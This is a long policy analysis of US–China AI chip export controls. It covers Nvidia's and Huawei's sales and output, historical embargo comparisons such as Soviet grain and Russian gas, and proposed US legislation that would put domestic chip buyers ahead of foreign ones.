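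Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has therefore changed quickly. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein of 66% in 2024, and by the spring of 2026 Jensen Huang, then still chief executive, was saying that it had dropped to zero. Brookings concluded that American companies had no prospect of regaining their old position. But Huang's figure covered only official sales, and companies in China were still buying diverted Nvidia chips and renting others abroad. The share also didn't stay at zero. Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion in one quarter are about four-fifths of what Huawei expects to earn from AI chips in an average quarter of 2026. Huawei expects $12 billion for the year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025.

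Chinese officials have cited security concerns but said little else about why a country short of compute would refuse chips, so outsiders have to infer the reasons. Brookings argues that Beijing would rather have good chips later than good AI models now, and that it learned from the H20 ban not to build on hardware that Washington can take away. Clayton et al. expect this adjustment from a buyer that foresees a cut-off. Refusing the H200 also ensures that Alibaba and Tencent keep buying from Huawei, which they might otherwise avoid because it competes with them in cloud computing.

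In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations thought Beijing's refusal of the H20 was far more likely to be a negotiating tactic to get better chips. That looked plausible then, because the offer of the H200 came a few months after the refusal. The explanation fits later events less well, because Beijing got the better chip and still left most of the shipment in Hong Kong. A government that badly needed compute would probably have taken the H200s even if it was holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

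### Did the controls create a rival industry?

One reading is that the controls brought China's chipmakers the domestic customers that their government could not. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes decades of official pressure on Chinese firms to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results because foreign chips were better. Firms changed their minds when they faced losing the foreign chips. On this view, the most important results of the controls are Huawei's orders and the software that now runs on its chips. DeepSeek, for example, worked with Huawei's engineers before releasing its V4 model in April 2026, and it runs the model on Huawei hardware.

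Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, takes the opposite view. China's leaders identified chips as a strategic weakness more than ten years ago and have funded the industry heavily ever since, so if they could buy Nvidia chips, they would use them and continue to subsidise Huawei. Bresnick therefore argues that the controls do little to speed up self-sufficiency but do slow Chinese AI. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* agrees that China's push for self-sufficiency began before the controls, and argues that they forced Chinese firms onto inferior hardware at a critical time. It cites estimates that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent and yields about a third as many working chips.

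The two sides are partly talking about different controls. The ban on chips gave Huawei customers, as CSIS says, but the ban on chipmaking tools limits how many chips Huawei can sell them. Without the tool controls, SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in 2019 and, according to AI Frontiers, would probably now be second only to TSMC in advanced chips. If so, the United States might well have created a formidable rival by banning chips while still selling tools. Restricting both has instead created a protected Chinese industry that cannot meet demand.

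State funding gives some support to the view that China would have built up its own chip industry anyway. Its national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, before any of these controls, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024. The rounds grew by 47% and then 69%, so the effort did speed up after 2022, but from a high level and not dramatically. The 2019 round came a few months after the United States first restricted sales to Huawei, so it is an imperfect guide to what China would have done without restrictions.

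Brookings' own comparison also supports the other side. To explain why Beijing would refuse good foreign chips, Brookings notes that China kept out Visa and Mastercard for years while a domestic payment network, UnionPay, grew. But the card companies wanted to sell to China, and no American rule stopped them. If China shuts out willing suppliers to protect a new industry, it might eventually have limited Nvidia even without the controls.

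A better test would be what Chinese companies buy when both governments let them choose. If Alibaba and Tencent could import H200s freely and still bought mainly from Huawei, that would be strong evidence that Huawei is a real rival. At the moment they want H200s and their government is stopping them, which suggests that Huawei's sales depend heavily on protection. Sales abroad would be informative too, because Beijing cannot order a Malaysian data centre to buy Chinese chips. The French and Indian programmes both fell short on this test.

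The manufacturing gap between SMIC and TSMC would show whether the controls are still slowing China. If SMIC's costs and yields approach TSMC's while it uses mostly Chinese tools, then the tool controls have only delayed China, and may have helped to create a Chinese toolmaking industry. If SMIC grows only by buying more of the foreign machines that remain legal, the controls are holding it back and tighter ones would slow it further. Total output is a poor measure because it also includes foreign dies and stockpiled memory.

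The remote-access rule starts to apply to existing data centres in February 2027, which should show how much Beijing will give up for independence. If many of the data centres' Chinese customers lose their rented chips and Beijing still leaves the H200s in Hong Kong, it will be hard to argue that a steadier American supply could have kept China dependent.

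## Does dependence on export sales restrain a supplier?

When Beijing left the H200s in Hong Kong, Nvidia lost sales and Chinese developers lost compute. Many people expect losses like Nvidia's to stop a chip-producing country from cutting off its customers for long, because its chip industry cannot survive on domestic sales alone. If they are right, buyers have little to fear from a dominant producer.

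### Why chipmakers want foreign buyers

Chipmaking has huge fixed costs. A leading-edge factory costs $20 billion or more before it produces anything, and designing a new chip takes years. After that, each extra chip costs little to make compared with its price. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue after production costs, so losing a $1 billion order leaves it with about $750 million less to spend on its next generation of chips. If a rival gets the order, it can spend the money on its own next generation.

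Jensen Huang made this case for years while he ran Nvidia. In May 2025 he called the export controls a failure, said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50%, and predicted that this market would soon be worth about $50 billion a year. Nvidia told shareholders much the same in its report for the quarter to 26 July 2026, saying that its exclusion from China's data centres had helped competitors "build larger developer and customer ecosystems to challenge us worldwide".

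A chip ecosystem is mostly software. Developers write AI programs for Nvidia's chips with its CUDA tools, and making those programs run well on Huawei's chips takes time and money. As long as Nvidia keeps selling, most developers have no reason to switch. If they have to switch, they improve Huawei's tools, which makes switching easier for the next developer.

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) extends the argument to phones, cars and factory equipment. Huawei already sells many of these products in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. If its AI chips became nearly as good as American ones, countries where Huawei devices are common might prefer to build Huawei data centres too. The paper therefore argues that American firms should sell China good chips, though not their best.

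A more general economic argument is that AI chips are capital goods, and capital tends to move to wherever it earns the most. If a Chinese manufacturer can make twice as much from an hour of computing as anyone else, it will pay smugglers or rent chips in a third country. A ban then works like a tax, raising the buyer's price for compute without stopping the flow, and the supplier loses revenue for little gain. The ban may not even protect anything important, because most of the benefit from AI could go to the countries that use it best, much as industrial countries gained more from oil than many of the countries that pumped it.

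### Weak points in the argument

The comparison with capital works better over decades than over a few years. A ban on chip sales can begin to affect the buyer's AI models within about two years, and a ban on chipmaking tools within about five. Markets and Chinese engineers may well undo much of the effect by the late 2030s. But a government that expects AI to transform its economy or its army before then has a reason to accept the lost sales.

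A trade restriction can do damage even when some goods get through. Russia has kept exporting oil since Western countries imposed sanctions in 2022, but it has often had to sell at more than $10 a barrel below the world price and pay for a fleet of old tankers to carry it. Chips should be easier to restrict than oil, partly because they are less interchangeable. A buyer cannot easily check a chip for hidden backdoors, so the American and Chinese governments would each pay extra for chips made under their own control.

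Developers can depend on American chips without depending on American AI, a distinction the software argument misses. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) reports that Chinese developers trained 100 of their 103 AI models in 2024 on American hardware. American chips helped Alibaba build its Qwen models, which by September 2025 had overtaken Meta's Llama as the world's most popular open models. The article contrasts these chips with Huawei's 5G equipment, which works only with Huawei's software. It favours renting out chips in American data centres instead of exporting them, because the provider then earns a steady income and can check what customers are doing.

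This does not refute Nvidia's narrower claim that sales keep developers on CUDA, and the 100 models are what one would expect if it were true. But a government might want foreign developers to stay on its software because that makes a future threat to cut them off more frightening. Keeping developers on CUDA is therefore a good reason to postpone a cut-off, but a much weaker reason to rule one out.

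Funding a rival does real harm, but the harm comes late. Huawei cannot yet make enough chips for China itself, and AI Frontiers noted that Huawei's plans included no chip to match the H200 before the end of 2027. The company expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, about what Nvidia's data-centre business earned every ten days in the autumn. Huawei may take Nvidia's customers in Brazil or Indonesia one day, but the officials who restricted the sales will probably have left office by then.

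### What sellers earn from China

A supplier that depends heavily on exports can still lose almost nothing by cutting off one country if it sells little there. The yearly figures below come from the *Segment Information* note in Nvidia's accounts, and the half-year figures come from its July report.

| Period | Nvidia's revenue | From US customers | From Taiwanese customers | From Chinese customers, including Hong Kong |
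|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $60.9 billion | 52% | 24% | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | $130.5 billion | 59% | 18% | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $215.9 billion | 69% | 20% | 9% |
| Six months to July 2026 | $177.8 billion | 70% | 22% | 7% |

Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers fell by $5.4 billion in the year to January 2026, during which the H20 ban took effect, while its revenue from all other customers rose by $91 billion.

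Nvidia sorts these sales by where its direct customers are headquartered, but those customers are often not the ones that use the chips. Many of the Taiwanese customers build servers for American cloud companies. European and Gulf buyers barely appear in the figures because they also buy through server makers.

The Chinese figure, $7.9 billion in the quarter to July, is misleading too. Nvidia's H200 shipments to China came to less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. Gaming and workstation chips cannot explain most of the difference, since the division that sells them took in only $7.2 billion worldwide. Presumably some customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong were buying for data centres elsewhere, or building servers for foreign clients. By comparison, one customer that Nvidia does not name provided 16% of its revenue that quarter.

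The fixed-cost argument has also weakened. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia spent about $13 billion on research and development. If it earned its usual margin in China, its gross profit there was almost $19 billion, enough to pay for all of that research. In the quarter to July 2026, it spent $7.1 billion on research and development and made a gross profit of $72 billion. Even without any Chinese customers, its gross profit would have covered its research more than nine times over.

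The licensed trade was also less attractive than it looked, because Nvidia could not pass any of the 25% tariff on H200s on to its Chinese customers. Licensed sales of $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October were about 2% of Nvidia's reported revenue of $115.8 billion. Nvidia forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, without any data-centre chip sales in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Adjusted for that quarter's extra week, the forecast implies growth of about 4%, which is slow by Nvidia's recent standards but hardly a crisis.

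Nvidia could need Chinese customers again. By October it had promised its suppliers $390 billion, up from $279 billion three months earlier and equal to more than three years of production costs at the current rate. If a few American cloud companies cut their spending, Nvidia would have to find other buyers for many chips, and it would probably lobby much more urgently for access to China.

### Allies with more to lose

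The other companies in the supply chain vary widely in how much they depend on China. TSMC got about three-quarters of its 2025 revenue from North American customers and about 9% from Chinese ones. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes TSMC's record profit in the third quarter of 2026 to strong demand for AI. ASML and some of the big American toolmakers made about a third of their machine sales in China in 2025.

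The restrictions follow this pattern to some extent. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell China its extreme ultraviolet machines, but ASML still sells many older machines there, and American toolmakers may still supply less advanced Chinese plants. Officials can defend this on security grounds, because older tools make less dangerous chips, but the companies have also lobbied hard to keep the business. Dependence on a buyer seems to affect which sales a government restricts more than whether it restricts any.

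A country can depend on chip exports more than any company's accounts suggest. Taiwan exported about $640 billion of goods in 2025, and more than two-thirds of that was electronic components and computer equipment. The United States took about 31% of its exports, and China and Hong Kong together took about 27%. If Taiwan's government put pressure on a large customer, it would therefore risk a good part of the island's income. When it threatened to limit chip exports in 2025, its target was South Africa, which buys very few.

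South Korea is more exposed. Chips made up about a quarter of its exports in 2025, or $173 billion out of $710 billion. In 2024 roughly a third of its chip exports went to mainland China, and nearly a fifth went to Hong Kong, which sends most of them on to the mainland. Samsung and SK Hynix also own large memory factories in China. The AI boom is shifting exports toward Taiwan, where most South Korean HBM goes for packaging, and Taiwan's share of South Korean chip exports has more than doubled since 2020. As that share grows, South Korea would lose less by cutting off Chinese buyers.

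China's reliance on exports did not stop it from restricting sales of rare-earth magnets in 2025, the year its trade surplus reached a record of almost $1.2 trillion. Its magnet exports had been worth about $3 billion in 2024, less than a tenth of 1% of its total exports, so it could stop selling them at almost no direct cost.

But buyers can retaliate against a supplier's other exports, as President Trump threatened to do after China's October 2025 export controls. China sold the United States about $420 billion of goods that year. A supplier's overall dependence on exports can therefore restrain it, because the more it sells to a buyer, the more that buyer can punish it.

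### Measuring the cost of a cut-off

Without retaliation, the yearly cost of a cut-off to the supplier, as a share of its sales, is roughly:

cost = s × (1 − r)

Here s is the buyer's share of the supplier's sales, and r is the fraction of the lost sales that other customers take up at the same price. If a buyer accounts for 20% of sales and other customers take up three-quarters of that amount, the supplier loses 5% of its sales.

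In 2019 Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer, with about 14% of its revenue. In 2020 the United States extended its export rules to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying it that September. TSMC's revenue in dollars still rose by about 31% in 2020 and 25% in 2021, because other customers more than replaced Huawei's orders. The cut-off therefore cost TSMC close to nothing. Nvidia is in a similar position as long as demand for AI chips exceeds supply.

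If the cost were all that mattered, governments would cut off buyers only when the formula gives a low number. An American grain embargo and Russia's cuts in gas supplies are useful tests of this, because the formula gives very different numbers for them.

### Grain for the Soviet Union, 1980–81

In January 1980, President Carter stopped the sale of 17 million tonnes of grain to the Soviet Union to punish it for invading Afghanistan. He let through 8 million tonnes that the United States had guaranteed under a 1975 agreement. The blocked sales were about 15% of American grain exports that year.

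Other customers soon bought most of the embargoed grain. Argentina refused to join the embargo and sold the Soviet Union as much as it could, so Argentina's former customers bought from the United States instead. The federal government also took over exporters' cancelled contracts and bought grain to support prices. Prices recovered within months, helped by a drought, and American grain exports reached a record that season. The Soviet Union still imported about 31 million tonnes, only a few million less than forecasters had expected before the embargo.

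Farmers still hated the embargo. Many had borrowed heavily to buy land during the export boom of the 1970s, and they blamed Carter when times got harder. Ronald Reagan campaigned on ending the embargo and lifted it in April 1981, when Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan. A later US Department of Agriculture study found that the embargo had not caused the farm crisis of the 1980s.

The farm lobby also made another embargo harder. A 1981 law required the government to compensate farmers if it restricted food exports but not other exports, and another law soon afterwards protected sales already under contract. In 1983 the United States signed a new agreement with the Soviet Union that guaranteed it even more grain. But Soviet buyers had learned to spread their purchases, and the American share of their grain imports fell from about 70% in the late 1970s to, usually, a third or less in the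 early 1980s.

The embargo cost the United States so little overall that, by the formula, it could have lasted. It ended because the people who felt they were paying for it could vote, lived in states that both parties wanted to win, and had a simple demand. The embargo was also plainly failing, so Reagan gave up very little by ending it.

### Russian gas for Europe, 2021–22

Russia had far more to lose. In 2021 it supplied about 45% of the European Union's imported gas, and Europe took roughly four-fifths of the gas that Gazprom, the state-controlled exporter, sold beyond the former Soviet Union. Gazprom could not replace its European buyers because the pipeline to China draws on different gas fields. In the formula, s was about 0.8 and r was close to zero.

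For decades, this dependence seemed to restrain the supplier. The Soviet Union began selling gas to West Germany in 1973 and continued even when Cold War tensions were high. Russia cut off gas to Ukraine in 2006 and 2009, which left some European countries short, but it was not trying to cut off its best customers. German governments concluded that trade made both sides safer, and they approved two Nord Stream pipelines under the Baltic Sea.

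In the second half of 2021, Gazprom met its long-term contracts but sold little gas beyond them, and it let the storage sites it controlled in Europe run low. The head of the International Energy Agency said in January 2022 that Russia could have sent Europe at least a third more gas. After invading Ukraine in February, Russia demanded payment in roubles, and from April it cut off countries whose companies refused, starting with Poland and Bulgaria. It reduced flows through Nord Stream to 40% of capacity in June, 20% in July and nothing by early September, blaming faulty turbines and Western sanctions.

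Scarcity let Russia afford its gas cuts to Europe for a while. European gas prices were around €20 per megawatt-hour in early 2021 and briefly passed €300 in August 2022, so Russia earned far more on each unit it still sold. The Russian state's oil and gas income rose by about 28% in 2022, although a one-off levy on Gazprom accounted for much of the rise. Russia also kept selling oil, which mattered more to its budget than gas. The cuts did not stop European governments from arming Ukraine, and they later hurt Gazprom's business. Gazprom made a loss in 2023, its first in more than twenty years, and Russian pipeline gas fell from about 40% of the EU's gas imports in 2021 to about 8% in 2023.

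Russia may have expected Europe to give in during the first winter, but it kept the gas off when Europe didn't. This suggests that it cared more about the war than about the revenue, and that the cutoff wasn't just a miscalculation that a more careful government would have avoided. By then Russia also had less revenue to protect. Within two weeks of the invasion, the European Commission had proposed cutting imports of Russian gas by two-thirds before the end of the year, so Russia could expect to lose much of its market whatever it did.

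### When a government holds back

The formula predicts the opposite of what happened in both cases. The United States gave up an embargo that cost it little, while Russia persisted with cuts that ruined its best export business. The outcomes differed mainly because of who lost money and what they could do about it. American farmers could help vote a president out, but Gazprom's managers worked for the government that was cutting off their customers, and ordinary Russians had no say.

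Dependence also restrains a supplier less when it thinks it is fighting for something vital. Carter wanted to punish an invasion that had already happened, while President Putin was trying to win a war. American officials describe advanced AI as a matter of national survival, and if they believe this, losing a few billion dollars in sales will not deter them from restricting exports. But they have sometimes acted as though they did not fully believe it, since Nvidia twice persuaded them in 2025 to let it back into the Chinese market, first with the H20 and then with the H200.

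Nvidia's success in 2025 suggests that a chip company can get export restrictions eased, as farmers did in 1981. But Nvidia has far fewer voters behind it than farmers had, its sales to China have shrunk, and Huang, its most persuasive lobbyist, has gone. The November remote-access rule is a fair test of how much restraint remains, and so far there has been little.

Export rules that hit many buyers at once have been harder to keep. The US government abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule within four months, while the core controls on China have lasted more than four years. Chip producers depend much more on the rest of the world than on China, and American officials would struggle to portray Switzerland or India as a threat. A government can therefore find it quite easy to cut off one rival but very hard to ration everyone for long, unless the rationing also serves powerful interests at home.

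A buyer's efforts to become independent can also weaken the restraint. When Europe announced that it would stop buying Russian gas, Russia had less reason to keep supplying it. Similarly, every H200 that Beijing turns away makes Chinese sales matter less to Nvidia, and so the next American restriction becomes easier to impose. Replacing imports protects a buyer from coercion in the long run, but the buyer may be more exposed than before until the replacements are ready.

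The country that orders a cut-off may also not be the one that loses the sales. In 2020 the United States forced TSMC to stop supplying Huawei, and it has pressed the Netherlands and South Korea to give up Chinese customers that matter far more to them than to American voters. South Korea's dependence on sales to China gives it a strong reason to hold back, but restrains Washington only as far as South Korea can refuse or delay.

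## Chip shortages as a reason to serve home buyers first

In a shortage, a chip-producing country can turn away foreign buyers without its chipmakers losing much. If home buyers would take every chip at the same price, the seller loses nothing by cutting off a foreign buyer, even one that used to be its best customer. Each chip sent abroad also leaves a developer at home waiting for one, so a government with nothing against the foreign buyer might still refuse the sale.

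Chipmakers often let queues form instead of selling to the highest bidder. TSMC reserves capacity for reliable customers such as Apple even if that means accepting lower prices, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. If chipmakers did sell to the highest bidder, refusing a foreign buyer who bid more would cost them the difference. With a queue, someone has to decide who waits, and governments may want a say in that decision.

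Refusing foreign orders can make a later shortage worse, because those orders help pay for new factories. But an advanced chip plant takes two to four years to build, and officials facing a shortage are unlikely to think that far ahead.

### How scarce chips were in 2026

Rising rental prices are some of the best evidence of a shortage, because computing normally gets cheaper as newer chips arrive. In the spring of 2026, an H100 cost more to rent than it had several years earlier. The typical rental price of an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank.

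Orders had also run far ahead of production. Nvidia had a backlog of 3.6 million Blackwell chips in late 2025, and in March 2026 Jensen Huang expected to sell at least $1 trillion worth of Blackwells and their successors, Rubins, through 2027. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that demand for its most advanced processes was about three times what it could supply. TSMC reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity.

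AI developers passed the shortage on to their users. In March 2026 Anthropic tightened usage limits on its Claude models at busy times of day. A few months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company was limiting use of its products and holding back new features and models because it lacked compute.

Memory was just as scarce. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so making more HBM for AI leaves fewer wafers for other memory. Some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025. All three HBM makers had sold their entire 2026 output in advance, and analysts expected sales of phones and PCs to fall by more than a tenth. The memory makers had overbuilt during the pandemic, and they cut investment in 2023 and 2024 while they were losing money. CNAS thinks this experience still makes them cautious.

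Much of this evidence comes from executives, who gain if investors believe demand is unlimited. But a company that turns away paying users is probably short of compute. Together with the rental prices, this makes a strong case for a real shortage in the first half of 2026.

In the autumn it became less clear whether chips were still scarce. In late November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) found that in the same month rental prices for one Blackwell model had risen within a week while another's had fallen, and that prices for the older H100 and H200 had risen. Unsold servers also don't prove that TSMC or the memory makers have spare capacity. Nvidia has not been acting as if it expected a glut. It has raised its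 total commitments to suppliers and customers to $540 billion, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

### American rules that put home buyers first

The January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 sales to China already puts American buyers first. Exporters must promise the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) not to delay American orders for any of their advanced chips, not just the H200. They must also certify that the exports will not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for users in the United States. The wording covers nearly all modern chips, including those in phones and laptops.

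Taken literally, the condition on factory capacity is almost impossible to meet while TSMC is turning customers away. CNAS doubts that any company could credibly certify that it meets the condition, and BIS has not explained how it would check.

Congress had already considered a stricter version. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would have given American buyers a right of first refusal on data-centre chips bound for China and other "countries of concern". The seller would have had to advertise the chips, wait at least 15 business days, and give preference to any American who wanted them. It would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders for comparable chips, that it did not expect the export to cause one within a year, and that it was not offering foreigners better terms. Without these certifications, BIS would have had to refuse the licence.

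Nvidia had a backlog of millions of Blackwells and could not honestly have signed, so the bill would have worked as a ban in 2026, though only until Nvidia had filled its American orders. The bill passed the Senate, according to Lawfare, but Congress left it out of the final defence law for 2026.

Its successor, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), has a similar clause. Before approving a sale to a country of concern, BIS would have to certify to Congress that the sale would not reduce the availability of chips or memory to Americans. BIS would also have to certify that the sale would not harm America's lead in total installed computing power, a condition unrelated to shortages. As introduced, the bill would cancel existing licences and ban the sale of chips that score 21,000 TPP or more, regardless of how many American buyers have.

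The AI OVERWATCH Act could soon become law. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, got it into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and other chip measures to the final version. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and that they would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

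### How many chips an export diverts

The Institute for Progress worked out a method BIS could use to check exporters' certifications. It distinguishes chips that already exist from chips not yet made.

Selling existing chips to China hurts American buyers only if at least one of them would have bought the chips at the price China was offered. IFP found little public evidence of this. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, and its combined sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Most customers wanted Blackwells. But Chinese buyers were reportedly paying about $27,000 per chip, less than the $30,000–34,000 that American sellers were asking online and more than the $17,000–19,000 that some customers reportedly paid. Some American companies might have bought at the Chinese price, and BIS would need Nvidia's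 private order books to find out.

New production is different. It takes chips away from Americans if three conditions hold:

- The chips for China and the chips for American buyers need at least one of the same inputs.
- That input is scarce.
- American buyers would otherwise have got the chips made with it.

IFP thinks all three very likely held in 2026. TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwells on closely related processes, and three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States. A natural experiment came in early March, when Nvidia, while waiting for Beijing to approve imports, reportedly stopped making H200s and used the factory capacity for Rubins that American companies had ordered.

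The number of chips lost follows from the memory each chip needs. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM, and a B200, one of the Blackwells, uses eight stacks of the same type. So 100,000 H200s use 600,000 stacks, enough for 75,000 B200s. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations a second and an H200 about 1,979 trillion, so the loss for each H200 is 0.75 × 4,500, or 3,375 trillion operations a second, which is 1.7 times what China gains.

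This is an upper limit, as IFP acknowledges. It assumes that memory makers cannot produce any more HBM and that American AI companies bear the whole loss. If TSMC instead cut back on phone chips, the loss would fall on people waiting for new iPhones.

Even the upper limit of the loss is small for the United States. Nvidia made about 250,000 extra H200s in early 2026. If each displaced 1.7 H100-equivalents, American buyers would have lost about 425,000 H100-equivalents. That is about eight days of American additions, if the world's stock of AI compute grows from 15 million H100-equivalents to about 2.7 times that during 2026 and three-quarters of the new chips go to the United States. The same H200s would have increased China's estimated stock by 13%. If all of the roughly one million H200s that the January rule could allow had to be newly made, the United States would lose about a month of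 additions and China's stock would grow by more than half.

The strongest reason to refuse these sales is therefore what China would gain from them. The shortage adds to the case, but shorter waits for domestic buyers would be little reason to fight so hard over eight days' worth of chips.

### China's own queue

China faces the same choice with its own scarce chips. In late 2025 officials were overseeing who got the remaining high-end chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China officials overseeing allocation of high-end AI chips, prioritizing homegrown options*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. They had also barred foreign chips from state-funded data centres. By April 2026 ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were asking Huawei for its Ascend 950 chips, and Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026) reported that Huawei could not make enough.

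These officials are dividing chips among Chinese companies, so they have not had to turn away many foreign buyers. But they have shown that they will overrule the market to decide who gets scarce compute, and they are unlikely to put a foreign buyer ahead of Alibaba.

### Masks, medicines and vaccines

The coronavirus pandemic is the best recent evidence of how governments treat foreign buyers when an essential good runs short. Taiwan banned mask exports in late January 2020, and South Korea did the same in early March. By late April, 80 countries and customs territories had banned or limited exports of medical goods, according to the World Trade Organization.

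The bans affected allies as well as rivals. Germany stopped mask exports in early March, even to other members of the European Union, until an EU-wide licensing system replaced its ban about two weeks later. In April the United States restricted exports of masks and gloves and pressed 3M to stop sending respirators to Canada and Latin America. India restricted exports of hydroxychloroquine, a drug some people hoped would treat Covid-19, then partly lifted the restrictions within days, after President Trump hinted at retaliation.

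Most of these bans were short. The EU ended its export licensing of masks and other protective equipment in May 2020 and Taiwan lifted its ban in June, though the American restrictions lasted until mid-2021. Mask makers could add machines in weeks, so the shortage soon eased. Chip factories take years to build, so a similar ban on chips could last much longer.

Vaccines were harder to make than masks. India's largest vaccine maker had been the main early supplier of COVAX, the scheme that provided vaccines to poorer countries. When infections soared in India in March 2021, the country largely stopped vaccine exports, and it began to resume them only that October. The United States had no formal export ban on vaccines, but its contracts with manufacturers kept nearly all American-made doses at home for the first few months. Its priority orders also held up filters and other supplies that Indian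 vaccine makers needed. The EU required export licences for most of 2021, but the only known refusal was for a shipment of 250,000 doses to Australia, which had few infections at the time.

### Telling rationing from denial

A government worried only about a chip shortage has no reason to favour some foreign buyers over others, since a chip sold to Norway reduces domestic supply as much as one sold to China. The pandemic export bans mostly made no such distinction, but the American chip measures apply only to China and a few other countries. CNAS wants to restrict sales to China because chips are scarce, yet it also wants the United States to keep exporting them "aggressively" to allies. It argues that American companies build most of the data centres these exports supply. That is a reasonable defence of selling chips to a Microsoft data centre in Norway, but not to a Norwegian-owned one.

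Outsiders can also check whether a restriction depends on the shortage. The GAIN AI Act would have allowed exports of any chip that no American had asked for. Baker Botts' *America First for AI Chips* describes a version of the bill that added a condition: foreign buyers must not use the chips to compete with American companies outside the buyers' own countries. That condition would protect American market share even in a glut. The AI OVERWATCH Act has a clause about shortage, but its ban on the most powerful chips would also apply in a glut, so the act is mainly a denial measure.

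Politicians' statements are weaker evidence, because a government with several motives can emphasise whichever is easiest to defend. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the AI OVERWATCH Act, argues both that American companies should not have to wait in line behind Chinese ones and that a lack of chips is holding back Chinese developers. Representative Keith Self was blunter, saying "These chips should and will stay in the United States" after describing their use in military targeting and surveillance (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*).

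The servers that went unsold in November may soon make it easier to test whether the rules are only a way to ration chips. If they are, and the shortage is really ending, the government should start to relax them, but Congress is preparing to tighten them.

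## Who could dominate AI chips in the 2030s, and would they ration them?

China is the only country outside the United States and its allies that is trying to build the whole AI chip supply chain. If it succeeded, Beijing could decide who gets chips in the 2030s, and American companies might have to wait for them. American lawmakers who want tighter chip controls assume instead that the United States and its allies will keep making nearly all the world's AI chips.

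### Huawei's output and its memory problem

Huawei accounts for about four-fifths of the AI computing power that Chinese chip companies produce. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, worth 880,000 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million, worth 23 million. Nvidia would make about four times as many chips, and its average chip would be more than six times as fast. If Nvidia makes three-fifths of the world's new AI compute, Chinese companies together make about 3%.

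Memory holds Huawei back more than anything else. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the American restrictions of December 2024 took effect, and Huawei is using up the last of its share this year. Epoch AI sorts Huawei's 2026 chips by the source of their memory:

| Source of memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phone-type memory, slower than HBM | 750,000 |
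| Foreign HBM from the stockpile or from smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Only the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM have both fast memory and a supply that no foreign government can cut off. They amount to about 120,000 H100-equivalents, or half a percent of Nvidia's output.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make just under 1 million H100-equivalents with Chinese HBM in 2028, eight times as many as in 2026. Nvidia would make nearly 100 million. The Huawei estimate assumes that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. It leaves out chips with ordinary memory, which provide over two-fifths of Huawei's compute this year, so it is too low if Huawei keeps making them. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese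 firms could sell it in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would make only about 11 million H100-equivalents.

### The roadmap to 2031

Huawei plans a new generation of Ascend chips every year and says that the 960 in 2027 and the 970 in 2028 will each double the performance of the one before. Its manufacturer, SMIC, can contribute little to these gains because, without extreme ultraviolet machines, it fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. TSMC fits about 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips, and Epoch AI expects this twofold lead to last through 2030. Huawei must therefore get most of its gains from larger pieces of silicon or more of them in each package, both of which raise the risk of a defect.

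If Huawei's plan works, its Ascend 970 will in late 2028 come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, four years after the B200 came out. Nvidia is improving its chips faster, so its per-chip lead should grow from about 7-fold now to 17.5-fold in 2027.

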